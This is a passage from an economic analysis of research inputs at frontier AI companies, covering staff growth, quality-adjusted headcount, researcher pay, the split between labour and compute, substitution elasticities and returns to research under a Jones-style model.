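The claim is wrong only if OpenAI's research share rose. Suppose half of its 375 employees were capabilities researchers in February 2023. By March 2026 it had about 4,500 employees, so more than half of the roughly 4,125 it added would need to be researchers. At the end of that period, research made up 7% of its job openings and sales-related work made up 28%. Unadvertised hiring and narrow job categories would have to explain a large part of the gap between 7% and more than half, though they could explain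 some of it.

If only 20% of OpenAI's staff were researchers in early 2023, the claim would be false if researchers made up even slightly more than 20% of later hires, and the postings don't rule that out. But such a low share seems unlikely for a company of 375 people that had released ChatGPT only a few months before. The postings also cover only the last part of the period, with sales openings rising from 18% in early 2025, so the evidence for 2023 and 2024 is indirect. Even so, the claim is probably right for OpenAI, and also for Anthropic, which had almost no revenue in 2023 and has since built a large sales operation.

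Google DeepMind may be different, because Google's existing sales organisation sells its Gemini models. Lindsay classified 36% of DeepMind's job openings as research and only 6% as sales. DeepMind may have kept a steadier research share because it had less need to hire salespeople. If so, its researchers grew at about the same 1.4x a year as its total staff, and the gap in growth between it and its rivals is smaller for researchers than for total staff.

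The table below applies three hypothetical changes in the research share to the actual growth in total staff from early 2023 until March 2026 for OpenAI and September 2026 for Anthropic.

| Hypothetical change in research share | OpenAI researchers | Anthropic researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.2x a year | 3.0x a year |
| Fell by half | 1.8x a year | 2.5x a year |
| Fell by two-thirds | 1.6x a year | 2.2x a year |

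Even if the research share of staff had fallen by two-thirds, for example from 60% to 20%, the number of researchers would still have grown quickly at both companies. Hiring on that scale outweighs even a large change in the mix of staff when it continues for three years or more, but the mix can matter more over a single year. If Anthropic's research share fell from 40% to 30% in a year when total staff grew 2.7x, its number of researchers would have only doubled. Openings had shifted so far towards sales by March 2026 that the number of researchers has probably grown more slowly since then than the averages in the table.

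## Adjusting headcount for the quality of researchers

Doubling a company's research staff does not double its research if the new hires are less able than the existing staff, or if researchers get in one another's way. A headcount does not account for either problem. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), for example, measures research input as the number of people in occupations relevant to AI research, on the argument that ideas arrive at a roughly constant rate per scientist. This measure is reliable only if the average researcher stays about as productive as the number of researchers grows.

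*Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) already suggested measuring the human effort behind AI in "quality-adjusted research years". Quality-adjusted headcount applies the same idea to the staff at a given date. An analyst sorts the capabilities researchers into groups, gives each group a weight relative to a reference researcher, and adds up number times weight:

Q = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

Here n is the number of people in a group and w is the weight of each. Dividing Q by the number of researchers R gives their average weight, so:

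growth in Q = growth in R × change in average weight

As with the research share, only proportional changes in the average weight affect the growth rate.

The formula allows enough weak researchers to replace any strong one, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds implausible. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks, some of which AI systems cannot do however many copies run. For human labour, he still uses the growth of total staff, which is 0.86 log points or about 2.4x a year. Adding researchers up this way is a reasonable approximation for a company whose mix of people changes gradually, but not for extreme cases like the students.

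### Choosing the weights

Labour economists usually weight workers by pay. In a competitive market, employers hire from each group until the last person hired adds about as much value as they cost, so people who earn twice as much should contribute about twice as much. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same principle to combine people and computing power, weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending.

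Suppose a company has 90 engineers who earn $500,000 each and 10 leading researchers who earn $10 million each. If labour is weighted by pay, each leading researcher counts as 20 engineers, so those ten people supply 69% of the company's labour input. If the company hires another 90 engineers, its headcount grows by a factor of 1.9, but its pay-weighted labour grows by a factor of only 1.3.

Weighting researchers by pay is less reliable for comparisons over time, because pay can rise without anyone doing more research. Anthropic's share-based pay, for instance, has risen much faster than its headcount. An analyst who uses total pay must therefore adjust for the rising price of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues know of no ready-made price index that fits AI research spending, since computing gets cheaper quickly and wages do not.

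Weighting by seniority avoids that problem, but frontier AI companies give many staff the same vague job title. Years of experience are not a much better guide. Researchers learn which experiments are worth running by watching many others succeed or fail, but some of that knowledge goes out of date when the field adopts new methods. Even a rough split by seniority would still help. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish staff numbers by seniority and to list researchers and engineers separately, so that analysts can treat them as different inputs.

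Publication records are public and easy to count. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) compares companies by their publications, citations, training runs and contributions to algorithmic innovation, and credits Google, OpenAI and Meta with a large fraction of the innovations behind large language models. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, which tests whether AI models can predict the value of a research approach, ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations. But an engineer who keeps a training run going may publish nothing, and companies have good reason to keep their most valuable methods secret. If a company publishes less each year, its researchers will appear to be getting worse when judged by its publications, even if they are improving.

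Experts can take account of unpublished work when they judge researchers, but they disagree, even about single proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. They estimate that, 77% of the time, an experienced safety researcher identifies the proposal in a pair that such researchers prefer, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts have more evidence when they judge a colleague's whole career, but the colleague's reputation may also influence them.

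### What the pay war of 2025 shows

In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began offering executives and researchers at rival companies pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases $1 billion. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI responded in August by giving some research and engineering staff one-time bonuses, a few worth millions. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee, about 34 times the inflation-adjusted average pay at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public.

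The average OpenAI employee is unlikely to have been 34 times as productive as the average employee of those companies. The $1.5 million is also an average over the whole workforce, including salespeople, so it is weak evidence about researchers in particular.

The timing suggests that much of the increase was a change in price, since a new bidder had entered the market and researchers are unlikely to have become several times more able over one summer. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI automation, allows for a scarcity of researchers. Its central assumption is that a 1% rise in research spending buys only about 0.35% more labour input, so doubling spending would yield about 1.27x the labour. It considers values for this elasticity from 0.25 to 1.

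Large differences in pay can also come from small differences in ability. If a researcher directs $1 billion of experiments and gets 5% more out of them than the next best candidate would, that researcher is worth an extra $50 million to the company, although the two candidates are almost equally good. A company with more compute should therefore pay more for the same slight advantage in judgement.

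Pay also reflects the value of keeping people away from competitors. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that some top OpenAI researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. To stop staff from joining a start-up founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, the company reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and additional equity of $20 million or more. Google DeepMind reportedly enforced agreements that barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months, while paying them their normal salaries to do no work. A pay-weighted headcount would give these idle researchers a high weight even though they contributed nothing during that time.

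The pay war is therefore strong evidence of scarcity and rivalry, but weak evidence of how much researchers differ in productivity. It suggests that companies consider the best researchers hard to replace, since otherwise they would hire cheaper ones, although pay probably exaggerates how much better the best are.

### The survey of research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses expert judgement instead of pay to estimate differences in researcher quality. It separates coding, which determines how fast a project can carry out experiments, from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Its developers asked AI researchers how much faster algorithmic progress would be with top human taste than with median taste. The central estimate was 3.7x.

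"Top" here means the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The model assumes that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, which works out at about 1.5. A researcher at the 90th percentile would have about 1.7 times the median taste. These differences are substantial, but much smaller than those in pay.

AI Futures Project warns that its estimate relies on a model in which only some parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The survey results on whether taste rises by a constant factor come from just 12 people. One of the model's developers would prefer an experiment in which many researchers work separately on the same problem, such as training a small language model as fast as possible, but thinks it would be hard to do well.

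Another problem is that the model averages taste across a company's researchers. In a company of 1,000 with the assumed distribution, replacing the best researcher with a median one would lower average taste by only about 0.25%. That seems too little if the best researcher sets the direction for everyone else. If that researcher chose every experiment, the same replacement would cut the company's rate of progress by almost three-quarters. Most companies presumably fall between these cases. One of the model's developers accepts that the best people may contribute more than an average implies, and says the team ran out of time to change the method.

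The 3.7x figure describes the speed of a whole project, so using it as an individual's weight requires an extra assumption. Under that assumption, each of the ten leading researchers in the earlier example has a weight of 3.7 instead of the 20 based on pay. Hiring another 90 engineers then raises the company's labour input 1.7x, which is closer to the 1.9x rise in headcount than to the 1.3x rise calculated from pay.

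### Weaker hires and crowded teams

A company that hires the best available people first must hire weaker ones as it expands. The survey gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a company can choose from 10,000 candidates whose taste varies as the model assumes, and that it always identifies the best. The top 100 would average 3.1 times the median taste, and the top 1,000 would average 2.1 times. Growing from 100 researchers to 1,000 would then raise quality-adjusted headcount about 6.9x instead of 10x. If headcount grew 2.2x a year during that expansion, quality-adjusted headcount would grow about 1.9x a year.

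Real companies can't rank candidates this well. Their early hires will include some weaker people and their later hires some excellent ones, so the decline would be smaller. It would be larger, though, if researchers differ as much in ability as they do in pay.

The parallelisation penalty is the loss that arises because twice as many researchers working at once do less than twice the work. Two teams may run the same experiment without knowing it. Larger groups spend more time on coordination, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished. Economists usually represent the penalty with an exponent between 0 and 1, which also appears in the equation that links research effort to progress:

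effective labour = Q^λ

Tadepalli calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. If λ is 1, there is no penalty. If it is 0.5, doubling the quality-adjusted headcount gives 1.41x the effective labour. The forecast that uses the 3.7x figure sets λ at about 0.5 for coding labour. *GATE* uses about 0.4, based on evidence from the chess program Stockfish, so a doubling would give 1.32x.

The two corrections compound. Suppose 100 researchers of weight 0.5 join 100 of weight 1. Headcount doubles, but the quality-adjusted total rises from 100 to 150, a factor of 1.5. With an exponent of 0.5, research output grows by a factor of only 1.22, the square root of 1.5.

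The table applies the same steps to OpenAI between February 2023 and March 2026. Only the growth in total staff comes from actual counts. The other rows are hypothetical and assume that the research share halved, the average researcher's weight fell by a quarter and the exponent is 0.5.

| Quantity | Growth over the period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 12x | 2.2x |
| Capabilities researchers | 6x | 1.8x |
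| Quality-adjusted headcount | 4.5x | 1.6x |
| Effective labour after the parallelisation penalty | 2.1x | 1.3x |

The penalty makes the largest difference in this example, because an exponent of 0.5 halves the log growth rate however good the new hires are. It is also easy to count twice. If an analyst compares past progress with the growth of unadjusted headcount, the result already includes any losses from crowding, and applying the exponent to future headcount would subtract them again.

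Over a longer period, the corrections could be very large. In a 2025 forum discussion about bottlenecks in AI research, one participant estimated that human labour in frontier AI research had grown 1,000-fold, or perhaps 10,000-fold, since 2012, but only about 100-fold after adjusting for quality and the parallelisation penalty. Over 13 years, that lowers growth from between 1.7x and 2.0x a year to about 1.4x. Another participant guessed that labour had grown 100-fold in a decade, and 10-fold after similar corrections. Each participant's corrections roughly halve the log growth rate, but neither participant measured anything, and a parallelisation penalty exponent of 0.5 would by itself account for most or all of the reduction.

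### Why later hires might be better

The assumption that quality falls as a company grows depends on the pool of candidates staying fixed. In early 2023, few people outside the field had considered working at OpenAI. Since then, high pay and the success of ChatGPT have given able physicists, mathematicians and software engineers a strong reason to apply. If the pool in the earlier example grew from 10,000 to 100,000 while the company grew from 100 researchers to 1,000, the company would still be hiring the top 1%, and average quality would not fall.

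Researchers also improve with practice. AI coding tools may speed this up by letting them run more experiments, which gives them more feedback on which ideas work. But a fast-growing company always has many beginners. When headcount grows 2.7x a year, 63% of the staff have been there for less than a year, even if nobody leaves. As long as growth stays at that pace, the proportion of beginners stays the same, so learning on the job raises the level of research input without changing its growth rate.

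When hiring slows, researchers' learning on the job temporarily makes quality-adjusted headcount grow faster than headcount. Suppose researchers have a weight of 0.5 in their first year and 1 after that, and nobody leaves. At steady growth of 2.7x a year, the average weight is 0.69. If headcount then grows only 1.5x in the following year, first-year researchers fall to a third of the staff and the average weight rises to 0.83, so quality-adjusted headcount grows 1.8x. The average weight stops rising once growth has settled at the slower pace.

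There is no good public evidence on whether the average researcher at a frontier company is better or worse than three years ago. A moderate decline in quality seems more likely than an increase because the companies have grown so quickly, though the larger pool of applicants may have offset much of the effect. The case for a parallelisation penalty is stronger, since it does not depend on how good the new hires are.

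### Poaching

When a researcher moves from one frontier company to another, the new employer's quality-adjusted headcount rises and the old employer's falls, but the field's total does not change. Suppose two companies have 100 equally good researchers each, and one doubles its research staff by hiring 30 people from the other and 70 from elsewhere. Together, the two companies have grown only 1.35x, from 200 researchers to 270. Growth figures for the most successful recruiters therefore overstate growth across the frontier.

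Anthropic seems to have gained from such moves. Nolan cites the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For Google DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Without the number of people who moved, we can't tell how much of Anthropic's growth came from hiring its rivals' staff. New companies can hire a large share of their staff this way. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had built a team of about 60 for her start-up, including 20 who had come from OpenAI before she announced the venture.

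Poaching can temporarily reduce the field's research input. If a researcher spends a year idle under a non-compete agreement, the field loses a year of their work, and the team left behind may lose time finding a replacement. But some people do better work after a move, for example because the new employer gives them more compute or freedom.

A researcher who changes companies also brings knowledge of what worked at the old one, which can help the new employer catch up without advancing the frontier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* discusses how companies with little compute may try to compete through better research. But a new method that helps every company equally leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged. The field has still made progress, although no company has gained on another. Poaching can instead change which company leads without making the field more efficient.

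## How researchers and computing power combine in AI research

A researcher with an idea for a better training method can seldom tell whether it will work without testing it. The test requires training one model with the change and another without it, and both runs need chips that colleagues also want. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews by the research organisation Forethought, one AI researcher reported a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Hiring another researcher at that company would mostly have made the queue longer. How much an extra researcher adds therefore depends on how much compute is available for experiments.

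### Research effort as an index

Cunningham and colleagues combine three inputs to research into a single index, research effort: human researchers, experimental compute and the AI systems that do research work. The index has no natural unit, so only its growth matters. Calculating that growth requires a weight for each input. The right weight is the input's elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed.

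Nobody outside the companies can observe these elasticities, and the companies may not know them either. But if a company does its research as cheaply as possible, outsiders can infer them from its spending. Suppose it spends $1 billion a year on researchers and $2 billion on experimental compute. If the last $10 million spent on researchers achieved more than the last $10 million spent on compute, the company could get more research for the same money by moving some of its budget to researchers. The mix is cheapest only when the last dollar spent on each achieves the same amount. At that point, 1% more compute costs $20 million and 1% more researchers costs $10 million, so the extra compute must add twice as much research effort, which means the elasticity of compute is twice that of labour.

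If doubling every input doubles research effort, the elasticities also add up to one. In this example they are one third for labour and two thirds for compute, exactly the shares of spending. Growth in research effort is therefore an average of the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by spending:

g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

Each g is a log growth rate and each S is a share of research spending. L stands for human researchers, E for experimental compute and K for the compute that runs AI systems for research. The assumption about doubling is harmless because the index only adds up inputs. If twice the research effort brings less than twice the discoveries, that loss is counted in the return to research, the ratio linking research effort to algorithmic progress.

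The assumption that companies minimise cost matters more. A company may be unable to hire 500 more good researchers this year at any reasonable wage, and it can't easily cancel a long contract for chips. Cunningham and colleagues reply that spending still shows what the company believes each input is worth. Spending is useful evidence for this reason, but the company's beliefs can be wrong.

### What companies spend on people and compute

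Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that research staff accounted for about a third of the cost of training frontier models. This is the usual figure for labour's share, but it describes an earlier generation of models, and both pay and compute budgets have since grown greatly.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. About $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of released models, and the other 90% went to experiments, basic research, synthetic data and similar work. Epoch AI based this split on press reports of OpenAI's total compute costs and its own estimates of the training cost of each model OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

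The 90% is a share of compute, though, and doesn't measure how spending is split between compute and people. That split depends heavily on how we count stock awards. The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024. With $4.5 billion of research compute, that makes labour's share of combined spending about 13%. But OpenAI's stock awards, at an average of $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees, come to about $6 billion. Epoch AI gives projected research and development compute of about $9 billion for 2025. If 90% of that again went to research rather than final training runs, and the awards cover a single year, labour's share is 43% before counting salaries. Both estimates include the pay of salespeople and other staff, so they overstate researchers' share.

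Anthropic's prospectus suggests a similar range. In the first half of 2026, the company recorded $2.2 billion in share-based pay and spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. On these figures, share-based pay was 27% of the total. Including cash salaries and stock awards not yet recorded would raise that share, while excluding the pay of non-researchers would lower it. A third is therefore still a reasonable guess for labour's share, but anything from 15% to 40% would fit the evidence.

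Suppose labour grows 2.3x a year, the combined rate for total staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, and compute grows 3.7x. With shares of one third and two thirds:

g_R = ⅓ × ln 2.3 + ⅔ × ln 3.7 = 0.28 + 0.87 = 1.15

Research effort then grows about 3.2x a year (e^1.15). Labour accounts for about a quarter of that growth, less than its one-third share of spending, because it grows more slowly than compute.

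The 3.7x growth in compute is an assumption and may be high. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 3.3x a year in the world's total stock of AI chips. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose only 1.8x between 2024 and 2025, so the price of compute would have had to halve in a year for the quantity to grow 3.7x. Growth in 2026 looks faster. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, roughly three times its 2025 budget, although that total includes serving customers.

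Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2x a year |
| Labour's share is 13% | 3.5x a year |
| Labour's share is 43% | 3.0x a year |
| Labour grows 1.8x, as it would at OpenAI if its research share had halved | 2.9x a year |
| Compute grows 3.3x | 2.9x a year |

The result hardly depends on the shares, because both inputs have been growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues use growth of 3x a year for both labour and experimental compute, so the shares make no difference. The shares would matter far more if one input stopped growing.

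This sum leaves out AI systems. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, so it must have started below 1%. Ignoring AI is therefore reasonable for the years before 2026, but much less so now. An average with fixed weights works badly for an input whose share changes that fast.

### Why another estimate gives labour four fifths

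Michael Douglas and Sergiy Verstyuk reach almost the opposite weights in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. They give labour an elasticity of 0.8 and computing 0.2, using a standard production function:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is the output of AI research, K the stock of computing power, L the number of researchers and A a measure of productivity. With these weights, labour growth of 2.3x and compute growth of 3.7x would raise research effort only 2.5x a year, and labour would account for 72% of the growth instead of a quarter.

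Douglas and Verstyuk took the 0.8 in this formula from American national accounts for 2017, as the share of value added that the scientific research and development industry paid to its employees. They then checked whether the formula matched the long-run growth of papers, patents and test scores over about five decades, adjusting only the overall level of the curve and not the 0.8.

The formula fits the data on papers and patents fairly well. Both have doubled about every ten years, while computing power has doubled about every two. But with an elasticity of 0.2, that growth in computing power would double output every ten years even if the number of researchers never changed, so the fit is weak evidence about labour. Scores on machine learning benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the formula predicts. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest the reason is that computing power devoted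 to AI grew faster than the total, which is all they could measure. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had revenue equal to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

They infer elasticities from shares of spending, as Cunningham and colleagues do, but the two papers disagree because they measure different spending. The industry in the national accounts includes biology and engineering laboratories, which spend far more on people than on computers. Their labour series counts everyone in the United States who works as a computer scientist or systems analyst, few of whom have trained a frontier model.

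Value added also understates how much companies that rent their computers rely on compute. It is a company's output minus the goods and services it buys from others, including cloud computing. OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips in 2024, so its value added would have excluded billions of dollars of compute. By this measure, a company could spend six times as much on rented chips as on salaries and still appear to depend almost entirely on labour. Frontier companies' spending shares are better weights for recent research, even though outsiders know them only roughly.

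### Whether researchers and compute can replace each other

Spending shares describe the effect of small changes in researchers or compute. For large changes, it also matters how easily one can replace the other. A company short of chips could ask its researchers to think longer, design better experiments and run smaller ones. If that works well, researchers and compute are substitutes. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, they are complements, and extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do unless compute grows too.

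Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises cost raises its compute per researcher by σ%. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is exactly 1, each input's share of spending stays constant whatever happens to prices, as in the formula with 0.8 and 0.2.

The table shows how much research effort rises if a company adds researchers but no compute, starting from an elasticity of one third for labour:

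| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| 1 | 2.2x | 4.6x | No limit |
| 2 | 3.0x | 16x | No limit |

With σ at 0.5, no number of researchers could raise research effort by more than half.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how four companies responded to changing prices. Their data have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each, they calculated the ratio of research compute to staff and the ratio of wages to the price of compute. They then fitted a line relating the logarithms of the two ratios:

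ln(compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Each company has its own constant, so a company that always uses unusually large amounts of compute doesn't distort the slope. Wage data come from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where those exist, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company probably used, divided by how much arithmetic those chips can do.

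This first version gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that researchers and compute are strong substitutes. The estimate is high because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies increased their compute per employee by an even larger proportion.

The second version assumes that bigger models need bigger experiments. A test that settled a question about GPT-2 may not settle it for a model trained with thousands of times as much compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore count how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, rather than how much compute it has. If research compute and training compute both grow tenfold, the number of such experiments stays the same. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers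 without adding experiments contributes nothing.

The answers are so different because chips became cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that testing an idea at full scale became more expensive, even relative to wages. In both versions, computing took a growing share of the budget. That is a sign that researchers and computing power are substitutes if the price of the computing input fell, but complements if it rose.

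Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI that year imply that research used nine times as much compute as final training runs, though the two sources probably define training differently. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates would still hold. But a fixed ratio also implies that each company's supply of frontier experiments never changes, which is a serious problem because the method relies on changes in that supply. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The equation behind that estimate explains 98% of the variation in the data, but this doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because training compute appears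 on both sides of the equation.

The training figures are also far too low in absolute terms, because they cover only well-known released models. In an online discussion of the work, one critic calculated that they imply about $30 million of research compute at OpenAI for 2023 and 2024 together, when the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. The staff figures count all employees, which distorts the results unless researchers' share of staff stays constant, and that share has probably fallen.

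Another critic questioned the assumption that companies minimise cost, guessing that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5x, but doubling its chips only 1.18x. If so, the last dollar spent on researchers achieved about nine times as much as the last dollar spent on chips. Whitfill accepted that very fast hiring may have costs that don't show up in wages. The objection also applies to the spending shares used above, since the critic's numbers would give labour a weight of about 70%. Those numbers are guesses, but they show that the estimates depend heavily on companies having found the right mix of researchers and chips.

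Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt their first version. If it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. This is some evidence that researchers and computing power are complements, though not strong evidence, since both versions could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

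Experiments on the methods themselves give better evidence that researchers need large amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a 29th to reach a higher level. The advantage grew with model size, and extrapolating the trend to 2023 training runs gives a 352-fold reduction in compute from switching to even an early Transformer.

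A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data contributes another 3.7x at that size. All the other changes they counted, such as new activation functions and optimisers, contribute only 2.6x combined. All these gains multiply to 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of that in log terms. For someone still training models with the small compute budgets used in the experiments, progress over the whole period might have been only 20-fold.

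The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rely on a very long extrapolation. An LSTM tuned as carefully as modern Transformers might also have done better. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope between the two designs by a quarter in each direction, and the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a review of past methods and tests on a model of 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any size together saved 3.5x in compute. The Transformer saves 10x to 50x, but only in large models. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, brought no saving in training at the size he tested, although developers of large models have found it useful.

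If the best ideas look unpromising in small tests, researchers without enough compute will discard them. That would make researchers and large experiments complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though there are fewer runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that what a leading company calls a small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which is a lot by the standards of a few years ago or of independent researchers today. His reply seems right about the leading companies, but it also implies that they don't need to test every idea at full size. The number of frontier-sized experiments they can run therefore understates what their researchers can do.

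Cunningham and colleagues raise a different possibility, that companies found methods that suit large models because they expected more compute every year and had little reason to look for anything else. Researchers who expected a fixed supply of chips might have found more methods that work at small scale. This can't be tested against the historical record, because compute grew throughout the period.

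### What AI researchers expect

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee, providing 900 times as much labour. Experimental compute would keep growing at its usual pace, and the copies would run on separate chips.

Most of the five said the main limit was how long experiments take to run, and their estimates of the speed-up in AI progress ranged from roughly 2x to 20x. The most cautious expected three years of progress to take two years, and 30 years of progress to take ten. The most optimistic expected 60 years of progress in three. They disagreed largely about how much more a company could learn from the same chips. One thought that running experiments at the smallest useful scale would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, while another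 said 10x. Estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs ranged from 5% to 5x.

The researchers agreed more about where extra labour would help. The time needed to write code usually limits small experiments, so a company with more labour could run many more of them. Large runs depend on chips, and engineers have normally already removed most bugs in smaller runs. One researcher added that some methods can't be tested on small models. Training with human feedback, for example, works on GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2.

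The answers provide a rough check on the weights for labour. If 900 times the labour makes progress 2x faster, the average elasticity is ln 2 divided by ln 900, or 0.10. If it makes progress 20x faster, the elasticity is 0.44. A weight of one third would give a speed-up of about 10x, well within the range of answers. A weight of 0.8 would give about 230x, more than ten times the highest answer.

The interviews covered only five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. They were also imagining a 900-fold increase in research labour, far more than any company's hiring. If researchers and compute are complements, each addition to the staff helps less than the one before, so an average over that increase will understate what a company gains by doubling its research team.

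## How much algorithmic progress extra research effort buys

Given the inputs and weights in the previous section, research effort at the frontier has recently grown about 3.2x a year. Algorithmic efficiency has probably grown between 2x and 50x a year. These growth rates do not directly show how much progress extra effort produces, because each discovery changes how hard the next one is. A better training method gives researchers more to build on, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements to find.

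### The Jones model

The usual way to handle this relies on a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the model, the speed at which a technology improves depends on how much research people are doing and on how good the technology already is. More research brings more improvements, though usually less than in proportion. A better technology can make further improvements either easier or harder to find. For AI research, the model is:

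dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and dA/dt is the rate at which efficiency rises. The exponent λ is the parallelisation penalty, applied here to people and computing power together. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same research effort always raises efficiency by the same percentage. If β is 1, that percentage halves every time efficiency doubles.

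Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

g_A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Suppose λ and β are both 0.5. If efficiency quadruples while research effort stays the same, the growth rate halves. To get back to the old rate, the company needs four times the research effort.

Taking logarithms turns the powers into multiples:

ln g_A = λ × ln R − β × ln A

Over time, ln R rises at the growth rate of research effort, g_R, and ln A rises at g_A. So ln g_A changes at this rate:

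λ × g_R − β × g_A

Under steady growth, g_A does not change, which means that this expression is zero. Rearranging it gives:

g_A / g_R = λ / β

This ratio is the return to research, and efficiency growth tends towards the rate it implies. If efficiency grows faster than that, ideas get harder faster than research effort grows, so progress slows. If it grows more slowly, the opposite happens and progress speeds up.

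An analyst can therefore calculate the return to research from the two growth rates, without knowing λ or β. Steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β, so a return of 1 could mean that both are 1 or that both are 0.3. The difference affects how quickly progress would respond to a change in hiring, but not the size of the eventual response.

### Why steady progress takes more and more effort

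If β is above zero, a constant amount of research brings slower and slower progress. For efficiency to keep growing 3x a year, research effort has to grow 3x a year if the return is 1, 1.7x if it is 2, and 9x if it is 0.5. Once efficiency has risen 1,000-fold, keeping the same growth rate takes 1,000 times the original effort if the return is 1, and 32 times if it is 2.

Other industries show the same pattern. Bloom and colleagues (2020), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that steady growth in fields from agriculture to semiconductors required ever more research. But a field can still improve very quickly while ideas get harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) report an earlier estimate by Davidson that the return to research was about 7 for computing hardware, and about 5 for the kind of chips used in AI between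 2006 and 2022. With a return of 7, each halving of the cost of computing takes only about 10% more research than the one before. Eth and Davidson warn that both figures may be too high.

The model also implies that a one-time increase in research staff raises efficiency above the path it would otherwise have followed, after which growth returns to its old rate. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort and the return is 1, doubling the staff eventually makes efficiency 1.26 times as high as it would have been. At 3x a year, that gain equals about two and a half months of progress. With a return of 2, efficiency ends up 1.59 times as high, which is also about two and a half months of progress if the rate is 10x a year. The results are similar because an analyst who assumes faster progress also infers a higher return, and the effects of the two on the time gained nearly cancel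 out.

### Estimates for frontier AI

Cunningham and colleagues use growth of 3x a year for both algorithmic progress and research effort, so their return to research effort is ln 3 divided by ln 3, or 1. The contributor to the AI Futures Model who put OpenAI's staff growth at 2.3x a year got a higher return, using algorithmic progress of 10x a year and experimental compute growth of 3.7x a year. If people account for all of research effort, the return is ln 10 divided by ln 2.3, or 2.76. If compute accounts for all of it, the return is 1.76. With a weight of one third on people and two thirds on compute, effort grows 3.2x a year and the return is about 2.

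The table shows the return for other combinations. Effort growth is 2.5x when labour has a weight of 80% and 3.5x when its weight is 13%.

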